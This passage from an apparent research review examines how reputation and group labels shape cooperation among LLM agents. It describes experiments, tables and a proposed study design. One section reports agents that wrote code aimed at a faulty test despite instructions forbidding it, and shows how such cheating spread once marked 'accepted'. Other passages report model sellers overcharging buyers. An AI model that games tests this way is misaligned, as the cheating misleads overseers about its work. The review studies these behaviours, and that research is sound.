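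On average, groups that saw true family names took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens than groups without labels. They succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for unlabeled groups. These rates leave out the 25-agent version of Exclusion, which none of the labeled groups and only 8 of 100 unlabeled groups completed. Labels also reduced success when the agents had to elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question counted for the whole group. With nine agents, success fell from 82% to 75%.

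Agents divided along the labels even with the science questions, where they could have chosen a leader by judging one another's answers. In the first two games, they had little besides the labels to tell one another apart, which may be why the labels had such a large effect there. A shared family name is an obvious basis for a coalition when 12 nearly interchangeable agents need to agree on a leader, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that two others were "forming a Qwen coalition".

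Each agent also saw its own label. When the researchers gave models a false family name and asked which family they belonged to, 78% of answers repeated the false name. The experiment therefore can't separate how agents reacted to their peers' labels from how they reacted to their own.

Reputation labels might also create factions. If a registry labels some agents "reliable" and others "defectors", agents with the same label might side with one another regardless of what they did to earn it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

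*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when such biases divide a whole population. An agent that hears an opinion calculates how far it agrees. If the agent is biased, it adds an amount *b* to the result when the speaker shares its group label and subtracts *b* when the speaker doesn't. It then adjusts both its opinion and its trust in the speaker. In simulations of 100 agents, the population could split into two camps unrelated to the labels, or into camps that matched them. The outcome depended on both the size of *b* and how many agents were biased, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal how the population would split.

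### Labels or observed behavior?

In Lee's simulations and the two voting games, agents saw labels while learning how the labeled agents behaved. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen separated these influences in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents, in two groups with arbitrary names, played ten rounds in which each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents then made separate test decisions, with or without the history of those rounds and with or without labels. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the member of the other.

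In some test decisions, the agent gave up nothing by giving to others, while in others it could keep points for itself. The label had much less effect when the agent could keep points. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the effect fell from 9.6 points to 2.3. History added almost nothing when the agent gave up nothing by giving, because the label had already produced nearly the maximum favoritism. When the agent could keep points, history added 7.8 points. Under that condition, history produced more favoritism than the label in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models.

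The free version told agents that they would "receive nothing either way", which seems to have encouraged extreme choices. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of decisions in which GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one candidate fell from more than half to a quarter. When the model could keep points, it never gave all ten to one candidate. Lee's results are consistent with this. The trust gap shrank in all six models when agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their turns, although having fewer trust-building actions might have reduced the gap anyway.

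Chen then replaced the real history with scripted histories. In these tests, giving was costly and the prompt did not show the group labels, but agents could recognize the candidates by name. The table gives the average favoritism of four of the models. A negative number means the agent favored the candidate from the other group.

| Scripted history | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
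|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favors itself | +6.0 | +9.0 | +5.6 | +0.8 |
| Everyone divides points evenly | +1.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favors the other group | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Each group favors itself, but the candidate from the agent's group was stingy to it and the other was generous | +4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |
| Only the agent's own choices, which favored its group | +5.1 | +6.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
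| Only other agents' choices, with each group favoring itself | +4.2 | +8.4 | +5.0 | +0.7 |

Chen concludes that the agents conformed to behavior they had observed and had not acquired a group identity. After seeing their own group favor the other one, all eighteen models favored the other group too, whereas an agent loyal to its group should favor it even when other members don't. When decisions required agents to give something up, a real history also affected how they treated strangers who carried a familiar label. This suggests that agents used labels to apply what they had seen to agents they didn't know.

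Reciprocity could explain part of the reversal, because group members who favor the other group also give less to the agent itself. It can't explain everything, since most models also favored their group after seeing only their own past choices. Conformity and identity are less distinct than Chen's wording suggests, because people who identify with a group often follow its norms, including norms of generosity to outsiders. The results are therefore strong evidence that the agents have no fixed loyalty to their group, but weaker evidence that they have no sense of belonging to it.

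In ten of the fifteen OpenAI models, other agents' past choices produced more favoritism than the agent's own past choices did. If agents inferred what they were like mainly from their own behavior, their own choices should usually have had the larger effect. This result supports imitation over the self-inference described earlier, at least for favoritism between groups.

A good record can be misleading. After real rounds, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Chen calls this fairness self-fulfilling, because Astra agents began with even splits and so saw only even splits afterwards. A registry could accurately have labeled Astra "fair", but the label would not have predicted the 5.6 points of favoritism it showed after a history in which each group favored itself. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but mostly declined to favor its own,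 so some models may have a tendency that limits how far they conform.

The results for smaller models depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models showed the effect under every rewording.

### When one agent has earned a bad name

The fourth script comes closest to testing an earned reputation against a group label. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the generous outsider over the stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest favored their own group. When Chen made the labels visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also switched to slightly favoring their group, so a group label can outweigh an individual's record in some models. But the records described how each candidate had treated the agent making the decision, and a public score based on behavior towards others might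 carry less weight.

Chen also tested a public scandal, in which agents learned that an uninvolved member of their own group had been caught cheating. Agents running 14 of the 15 OpenAI models then gave that member nothing, but barely changed how they treated the rest of the group. In 14 models, nearly all agents would also give up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, far fewer agents running GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or o3 did so. All agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up a point to disavow the cheat, compared with only 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5.

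This is good evidence that agents punish individuals for reported misconduct. But the agents read a description of what the member had done, so the experiment doesn't show how much a label such as "cheat" would matter on its own.

### Names with reputations

A model's name is also a group label, but it can carry a reputation that other models learned from their training text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote blog posts on the same ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title when the posts showed their true author's name, a false name or no name.

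| Judge and author of the post | No names | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini judging its own posts | 45% | 11% | 51%, labeled as Claude's |
| Claude judging its own posts | 47% | 60% | 18%, labeled as Gemini's |

The percentages are how often the judge chose those posts as best. Gemini chose its own posts less often when they carried its name, which isn't what we would expect if it favored its own group. The names changed ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness less, by at most 12 points. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 posts and three models that are no longer current, but some of the changes are large.

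This supports the earlier concern that raters who see an agent's label may give its work lower marks, much as teachers' grades seemed to follow their expectations.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself has less predictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the player's own model name. In the first two experiments, the name was false; GPT-4o, for example, was playing against Claude Sonnet 4.

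When the prompts told both players to prioritize collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 fewer points per round (out of 10) to a supposed copy of itself than to an unnamed AI. When the prompts told both to maximize their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 more points to the supposed copy. Long and Teplica suggest that models may have been wary of an opponent with the same abilities, but this explanation seldom appeared in the models' reasoning.

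The researchers then reworded the prompts and no longer asked for reasoning or repeated the opponent's name each round. The differences in GPT-4o's contributions shrank to 0.5 points less in one comparison and 0.1 points more in another. In a third experiment, four copies of the same model actually played together. Under the cooperative prompt, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told so, although it had contributed slightly less to a supposed copy in the earlier experiments. Sharing a name therefore doesn't reliably make models cooperate.

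### How cheating spreads

Labels can also describe a piece of work rather than an agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that targeted particular tests. An honest agent could submit failing code or report the problem. In most of the experiments, agents could read their teammates' code in a shared record that marked each submission as accepted or rejected.

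Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat was enough to cause most of the increase.

Vaid measured the effect of the label by showing agents the same cheat and changing only how the record described it. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

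Vaid suggests two reasons. An "accepted" label looks like permission, and agents can learn from the code how to pass a test that honest code can't. A bad label removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. A registry that published details of an agent's misconduct could therefore teach other agents to do the same, even while warning them about the offender.

All 84 agents copied a cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's, but only 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented as the agent's own earlier attempt. Most of the OpenAI models in Chen's study were also influenced more by others' conduct than by their own.

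Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors but no "accepted" or "rejected" labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if another teammate's cheat carried no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the whole pattern and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

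### Does bad treatment make an agent worse?

A bad label can work through other agents only if the labeled agent also responds to how they treat it. Chen tested this response by scripting five rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. Afterwards, agents running on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points. On 12 models, they gave much less even to members of their group who had not been involved. Only the smallest models continued to give as before.

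An observer who saw only these later decisions might call such an agent selfish, and a registry might label it that way. If a false "defector" label had caused the mistreatment, the label would now look accurate. Chen's agents carried no such label, so this experiment supports only the claim that mistreatment leads to selfish-looking decisions, not that a label leads to mistreatment.

The damage could be at least partly repaired. Chen compared an apology from the two offenders, the return of the points they had taken, a public reprimand from the rest of the group, and no response. The reprimand best restored the victim's identification with its group in 14 of the 15 models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the victim's favoritism towards the group fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended was 2.3 points with no response, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned, and 9.3 after a reprimand.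 None of the three remedies repaired the offenders' own standing, and in the stronger models their victims still gave them almost nothing.

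## Do agents cooperate more when they know they are being rated?

Chen's mistreated agents kept more for themselves only after others had acted against them. An agent can also foresee bad treatment and behave well to avoid it, which is the incentive effect defined earlier. Most experiments on reputation among language model agents create this incentive and measure whether cooperation rises. Even a large rise doesn't show that agents come to fit their labels, because a purely selfish agent would also cooperate if a good reputation brought enough reward.

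### When a good reputation pays

Direct reciprocity requires the same two partners to meet repeatedly, so that each can return the other's help. Under indirect reciprocity, strangers help those who have a reputation for helping others. Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The recipient can't return the help, but someone else may help the donor later.

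In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that this kind of cooperation can survive only if *q*, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, is greater than *c*/*b*. In a population where everyone helps unless they know the recipient is a defector, an agent that is a donor once and a recipient once gains *b* − *c* if it helps. If it never helps, it loses nothing, but only donors who don't know its reputation help it, so it gains (1 − *q*)*b* on average. The agent therefore gains more by helping when *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

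If help costs 1 point and is worth 4, the threshold is 25%.

| Chance that a donor knows the reputation | Helper's gain | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.4 |

This calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund's simplest rule, image scoring, raises a donor's reputation each time it helps and lowers it each time it refuses, whoever the recipient is. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that errors make cooperation unstable under this rule. If an agent fails to help by accident, it loses its good reputation, and so does the next agent that refuses to help it. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) points out that raters may also lack information.

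For helping to be worthwhile, an agent must also value future points enough. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a donation game in which agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice. A point in the next round is worth γ points now. An agent that always helps and is always helped in return earns −*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* and so on, which totals (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²). If everyone refuses to help an agent after its first defection, it earns nothing from then on by defecting. Helping is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least *c*/*b*. With the same values of *b* and *c* as before, helping earns 1.33 points when γ is 0.5 but loses 0.21 points when γ is 0.2.

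This reasoning fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Selfish agents defect in that round because a good reputation can no longer benefit them. They then have no reason to maintain a good reputation in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

An agent can respond to incentives without having any view of itself. If incentives drive cooperation, agents should cooperate more when others can see what they do and when they expect to play for longer. The length of the game shouldn't matter much if agents cooperate because they accept a label as a description of themselves.

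### Does cooperation follow the incentives?

Zhu and colleagues tested this with ALIGN, a system in which agents gossip about one another. The prompts told agents that they were self-interested, far-sighted and rational. After a donor chose whether to help, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Donors knew in advance that the message would be permanent and that all future agents could read it. The table shows how often agents helped when the prompts said that the game would continue indefinitely, although each agent was a donor only four times.

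| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |

When the prompts announced a final round, the last four models in the table, which the researchers class as reasoning models, mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip. These models tended to help more when the prompt gave future points a higher value. In their written reflections, cooperative agents reasoned that helping would earn them a good reputation, which would lead others to help them. Incentives explain these results well.

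Some of the other models often helped even when they knew the game would end. Strictly rational agents wouldn't help in that case, but this doesn't prove that the models had accepted a flattering view of themselves. If their partners rewarded good reputations in the early rounds, helping in those rounds would have benefited the models anyway.

ALIGN agents did read other agents' judgments of them, because the messages went into a public log and into the donor's own memory. But every potential partner could read the same messages. To separate the effect of an agent reading its own reviews from the effect of partners reading them, the researchers would have had to hide the reviews from that agent alone.

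In a test of whether the wording of the gossip mattered, replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation when the prompt didn't explain that 1 was good. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. A word like "reliable" may therefore have more effect than a bare number. But this could be entirely because partners understand the word better, not because it affects the agent it describes.

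Jung and colleagues' experiment with public and anonymous choices, described earlier, is better at ruling out self-description as an explanation, because its models had no label of their own to read. They responded far more to an opponent's score than to having their own choice made public. A model's partners' reputations can therefore influence its choices strongly even when concern for its own reputation has little effect.

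When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest the models were exploiting trustworthy partners when doing so could not hurt their own reputation. However, the public version of the prompt also said that cooperating would add a point to the model's reputation and defecting would subtract one. Some models may have taken this as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, especially since the game had only one round.

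These results are available only as averages for three small reasoning models and two ordinary ones, which may hide large differences. A separate 30-round test measured how much more often each model cooperated with a generous opponent than with an exploitative one. The difference was 53 points for Qwen3 8B, 33 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model and only 2 for Olmo 3 7B, although all three are reasoning models. It was 7 points for Gemma 3 12B, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 12 points more with the exploitative opponent.

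Reputation was much less effective in *CoopEval*, a comparison by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0% is what the models would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

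| How the agents played | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| One round only | 7% |
| Repeatedly with the same partner | 59% |
| With changing partners whose recent acts they could see | 32% |
| With changing partners, also seeing the acts of those partners' past partners | 23% |

The researchers prove that a reputation system of this kind can, in theory, sustain full cooperation with the 80% chance of another round used here. But the agents gave one another little reason to build a good record. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Partners without a history appear mainly in the first round, so timing may explain some of the difference. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so a bad record certainly hurt an agent.

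One result contradicts the incentive explanation. In extra prisoner's dilemma tests by Tewolde and colleagues, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of the pattern in ALIGN. ALIGN agents read explicit judgments and knew that others would read judgments of them, while agents in the Tewolde tests saw only past acts, with no score or label. The models and games also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

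Extra information about past partners reduced cooperation, even though it should help agents distinguish a selfish defection from a refusal to help a cheat. One suggested explanation is that models may not handle long histories well. A reputation label would shorten that history, so it could improve cooperation by making the evidence easier for partners to use, without changing how any agent sees itself.

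### When buyers don't punish cheating

Being recognizable gives an agent a reason to behave well only if others act on what they remember. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets in which sellers know more than buyers, as in car repair. Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, and lasted 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a small or a big problem, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment fixed only small problems, while an expensive one fixed both. A dishonest seller could apply the cheap treatment to a big problem and charge for the expensive one.

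In some markets, buyers could recognize a seller from earlier rounds. The simulation had no public ratings, so each buyer knew only how a seller had treated it before. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment to buyers with a big problem. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment with nearly the same rules, run by Uwe Dulleck and colleagues.

| Sellers | Buyers could not recognize them | Buyers could recognize them |
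|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, goal of maximizing its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, goal of fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, goal of maximizing the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Buyers chose mainly by price and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. Honesty therefore earned sellers little, and as incentives would predict, they behaved much the same when buyers could recognize them. Everyone also knew that the game would end after round 16, so the earlier argument about a known last round applies here.

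The sellers' instructions had a far larger effect than their reputations. Telling sellers to aim for fairness instead of their own payoff almost eliminated this type of cheating.

Recognition also had inconsistent effects on buyers. When sellers had no stated goal, the four buyers together earned $184 over the 16 rounds if they could recognize sellers and $103 if they couldn't. When sellers maximized their own payoff, the buyers earned $55 with recognition and $160 without it. A reputation system doesn't automatically help the people it is meant to protect, at least when the agents acting for them don't use the information.

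### Agents that write their own reputations

Agents come closest to carrying their own labels in RepuNet, the system Ren and colleagues built for the simulations described earlier. After two agents interact, each writes a reputation for the other and updates its own. For each reputation, the agent considers trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence, writes a short description, and divides a total weight of 1 among five levels from "very bad" to "very good". When rating itself, it also uses its assigned personality and previous self-assessment.

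The agent then decides whether to keep the other agent as a possible future partner. It may also gossip about the other agent to a listener it chooses. The listener judges whether the gossip is credible, based partly on the gossiper's reputation, and updates its view of the agent they discussed. If the listener has dealt with that agent before, it can cut their tie.

The researchers tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, an energy-saving program that residents could join, and an investment game in which one player could break an agreement to share the proceeds. The table gives the rate of cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

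| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving program | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Written reputations greatly affected cooperation, but adding gossip had little further effect. About 90% of the gossip about the energy-saving program was positive, so agents rarely used it to warn each other about bad partners. The main result also held in the prisoner's dilemma with two other models. With the full system, cooperation rose from 10% to 95% for Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

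No condition removed only the reputations that agents wrote for themselves. The reputations they wrote for others helped agents avoid defectors, so even a selfish agent had a reason to cooperate.

Removing only the self-written reputations would be a better test, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of self-description either. Ren and colleagues define self-reputation as an agent's perception of how others evaluate it. An agent that writes "others see me as selfish" might cooperate more because it is reminded that it could lose partners, not because its view of itself has changed.

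### What counts as good behavior?

So far, a good reputation has mostly meant a record of cooperation. But raters may disagree about whether an agent that refuses to help a known cheat deserves a good reputation. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge such cases. In each of 43,200 prompts, a donor helped or refused to help a recipient whose existing reputation was given, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

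Nearly all the models agreed that helping someone with a good reputation is good and refusing to help them is bad. They disagreed about how to judge helping or refusing someone with a bad reputation. There are four possible rules for judging these two choices, and Pires and colleagues simulated how much cooperation each would produce if a whole population used it.

| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in the simulation |
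|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing, although all of them are now old. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. It produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same reputations, but almost none when individuals formed their own opinions and could disagree about who was bad. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments, which were close to image scoring, led to more cooperation in that case.

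Different raters can therefore give the same record opposite labels. One model might label an agent that refuses to help three cheats "reliable", while another might label it a "defector". Nearly all the models' judgments also varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names in the prompt, and even more with the context of the interaction. If an agent behaves differently from its label, the label may have been a poor summary of its earlier conduct.

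Prompts could change the rules that models used. When the researchers told four models to judge in a way that would maximize cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, but in the simulation with shared reputations, this rule produced less cooperation than stern judging or simple standing.

Each simulated individual followed one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation. Individuals tended to copy strategies that earned more. They were not language models and could not read a label or form a view of themselves, yet changing the labeling rule raised cooperation from 24% to 96%. A reputation system can therefore greatly increase cooperation without any self-description effect.

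### Why more cooperation isn't conformity

Conformity to labels and the incentive to earn a good reputation both push an agent labeled "reliable" towards cooperation. They usually have opposite effects on an agent labeled "defector", which defects more if it conforms to its label and cooperates more if it tries to repair its reputation.

Suppose half of a population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 30%. The table gives two invented outcomes after agents and their partners see the labels.

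| | "Reliable" agents cooperate | "Defector" agents cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the labels | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| After, if incentives are stronger | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| After, if conformity is stronger | 95% | 15% | 55% |

In the second row, cooperation rises by 20 points, mostly because the "defectors" act against their label. Someone who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that labels work by making agents conform. Conformity can also raise the average. If nine in ten agents were "reliable", conformity at the rates in the last row would raise it from 84% to 87%.

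Even an agent that keeps defecting after being labeled a "defector" may be responding to incentives rather than to the label itself. In one strategy that Zhu and colleagues analyze, donors never again help an agent once someone has reported it for defecting. That agent will get no help whether or not it helps others, so it has no incentive to help and will keep defecting indefinitely.

Average cooperation can also rise without any agent changing its behavior. Suppose ten agents cooperate 95% of the time and ten others cooperate 20% of the time. If all of them play equally often, the average is 57.5%. If other agents avoid the defectors, so that the defectors make only a tenth of the choices, the average rises to 87.5%. Partner choice could have contributed to RepuNet's results this way. But if its 93% cooperation rate counts all twenty agents equally, the ten with self-interested personalities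 must have cooperated at least 86% of the time on average, which would mean most of them acted against the character in their prompts.

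## When would a label reinforce itself, and how could that be tested?

A label reinforces itself if it changes an agent's behavior in a way that earns the agent the same label again. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the agent responds to the label and how strict the rule for assigning the label is. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this.

### A feedback loop with two labels

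Suppose an agent with no label cooperates in 60% of rounds. After every ten rounds, a registry labels it "reliable" if it cooperated often enough in those rounds and "defector" if it didn't. Over the next ten rounds, the agent's cooperation rate moves 15 points towards its label, to 75% or 45%. If the agent cooperates with probability *p* in each round, its chance of at least *k* cooperative acts in ten rounds is

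P = Σ (10 choose *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 10.

The table gives the agent's chance of earning "reliable" at the end of a ten-round period under two thresholds.

| Label during the period | Cooperates in | If "reliable" takes six acts | If "reliable" takes eight acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reliable" | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| "Defector" | 45% | 26% | 3% |
| Either, if labels have no effect | 60% | 63% | 17% |

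When six acts are enough, an agent labeled "defector" has a 26% chance of losing the label each period, so the label lasts 1/0.26, or about 3.8 periods, on average. If labels had no effect, it would last 1.6 periods. The "reliable" label also lasts longer, about 13 periods instead of 2.7. In the long run, the agent gains the "reliable" label as often as it loses it. If *g* is the share of periods in which it has that label, then 0.078*g* = 0.262(1 − *g*), so *g* is 77%. The agent's average cooperation rate rises from 60% to about 68%.

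When "reliable" requires eight acts, the same agent has the "defector" label about 95% of the time, and its average cooperation rate falls to about 47%. Each bad label lasts about 37 periods, compared with 6 if labels had no effect. With a threshold of seven, average cooperation would be 54%, so raising the threshold from six to seven makes labels lower average cooperation instead of raising it. In this model, labels raise average cooperation only if the agent is "reliable" more than half the time.

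Early luck also affects later cooperation. With a threshold of six, 37% of these agents get the "defector" label after their first ten rounds, although they are identical to the rest. In the next period, the labeled agents cooperate 45% of the time and the others 75%, so an observer would conclude that the labels were accurate. The gap then shrinks by about a third each period as agents gain and lose labels, and after five more periods it is less than 4 percentage points. With a threshold of eight, the gap halves each period, mainly because the agents who first avoided the label soon get it too.

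This loop keeps agents in place but doesn't make them steadily worse, because each label moves them 15 points from the same starting rate. The deviancy amplification that Wilkins described would require each additional bad label to lower cooperation further. If a second bad label in a row lowered cooperation to 30% and a third to 15%, the agent's chance of regaining the good label at a threshold of six would fall from 26% to 5% and then to 0.1%. If labels moved the agent only 5 points, bad labels would last 2 periods and average cooperation would be about 62%, close to what it would be without labels. An agent that tried to repair its reputation by cooperating 15 points more after a bad label would lose that label after 1.1 periods on average.

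The loop works the same way whether the agent accepts the label as a description of itself or reacts to how its partners treat it. Partners can also have their own reputation thresholds for cooperating. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, one agent always cooperated with opponents whose reputation was above −0.3 and always defected against those below −0.6. A fairly small drop in an opponent's score could therefore switch that agent from always cooperating to always defecting. These agents were not language models, but a language model told to avoid "defectors" could stop cooperating just as abruptly.

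### An experiment that separates the effects

Kraut had to compare different donors, but an experimenter can copy a language model agent together with its record. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* used a version of this method. After ten real rounds, Yujiao Chen attached several alternative futures to each agent's history, so that the same agent went through all of them. To test reputation labels, an experimenter could let an agent play ten rounds, copy it, and vary three things:

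- whether the label is true, false or absent
- whether the agent, its partners, both or neither can see the label
- whether later partners will see the agent's next label

When nobody sees the label, it makes no difference whether it is true, false or absent. That leaves seven combinations of label and audience, or 14 if each is tested both with and without future consequences.

The table shows how a "defector" label would change cooperation, compared with no label, if each of the effects defined earlier acted alone. It omits the training effect because the model's weights don't change during the experiment.

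| Who sees the label | Will later partners see the next label? | Self-description effect | Incentive effect | Peer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes or no | None | None | None |
| Agent only | No | Lower | None | None |
| Agent only | Yes | Lower | Higher, if the agent can repair its reputation | None |
| Partners only | Yes or no | None | None | Lower after the first round |
| Agent and partners | No | Lower | Lower, if the agent expects its partners to defect | Lower after the first round |
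| Agent and partners | Yes | Lower | Could go either way | Lower after the first round |

For a "reliable" label, self-description and peer effects should raise cooperation instead. The incentive effect is harder to predict, because an agent might protect a good reputation or exploit the trust it brings. The prospect of future consequences may raise cooperation even without a label, so the label's incentive effect is the change in cooperation it causes when those consequences are present, minus the change it causes when they are absent.

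The agent's first choice after receiving the label is especially informative, because its partners have not yet treated it differently. To confirm a peer effect in later rounds, the experimenter could record the moves that partners made against a labeled copy and replay them to an unlabeled copy. If the unlabeled copy defects just as much, the partners' behavior is enough to explain the change.

False labels help separate the label's effect from the record's. If an agent with a good record defects after being called a "defector", it isn't simply continuing its earlier behavior. But an agent that can read its record may notice that the label is false. The experimenter could avoid this by using a borderline record. An agent with six cooperative acts is "reliable" under one of the model's thresholds and a "defector" under the other, so copies of it could be shown either label truthfully. Partners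 who see only the label should react to a false one as they would to a true one.

The public and anonymous prompts that Jung and colleagues used are a good starting point for varying future consequences, but both should explain how the score works, not only the public one.

The sentence that explains a label can also have an effect of its own. In one of Vaid's early experiments on cheating, the version without an "accepted" label also lacked the sentence saying what "accepted" meant. A later experiment removed the label and the explanation one at a time, with 84 agents in each condition. An experiment on reputation should likewise remove the word "defector" and the rule that defines it one at a time.

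### Is it the label or just different words?

Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. Without the rewording test, the first result would have looked like clear evidence of gender bias.

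The amount of text changed can also affect a model's answers. In one set of triage questions, the share of changed answers from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% as rewording increased from 5% to 60% of the tokens. A label therefore needs a control of about the same length in the same place, such as an entry that lists the agent as "registered". Unlike a blank space, this entry also controls for the effect of being listed at all, since an agent may infer from any registry entry that someone is keeping track of it.

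Running the same prompt repeatedly is not an adequate substitute for rewording it. When Yang and colleagues used repeated runs, 14 of their 24 comparisons showed changes larger than the model's ordinary variation between runs. But 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the changes that rewording produced.

Their method can still detect small effects. Changing a biography from male to female made Qwen3-32B less likely to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse, by about half a unit of log-odds. This changed the model's final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. An experiment that recorded only whether an agent cooperated or defected could miss an effect of this size. When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can instead compare how likely each choice was. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*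 applied this approach to votes, calculating the probability an agent's model assigned to each peer's vote just before the agent responded.

A label about an unrelated trait, such as "fast" or "slow", would test whether the label's meaning matters. If "slow" reduces cooperation as much as "defector" does, the agent may be responding to criticism in general rather than conforming to the specific label.

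The label should also appear in several formats. Chen tested four, including plain prose and a compressed list of fields that resembles a registry entry. When agents lost nothing by giving, the effect of a group label varied by 3 to 5 points out of 10 between wordings. When agents could keep points for themselves, it typically varied by about 1 point. The main test should therefore require agents to give up something to cooperate.

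Finally, each copy needs a fresh context and a separate memory store. Otherwise an agent could save "I am a defector" in its notes during one condition and read it in the next.

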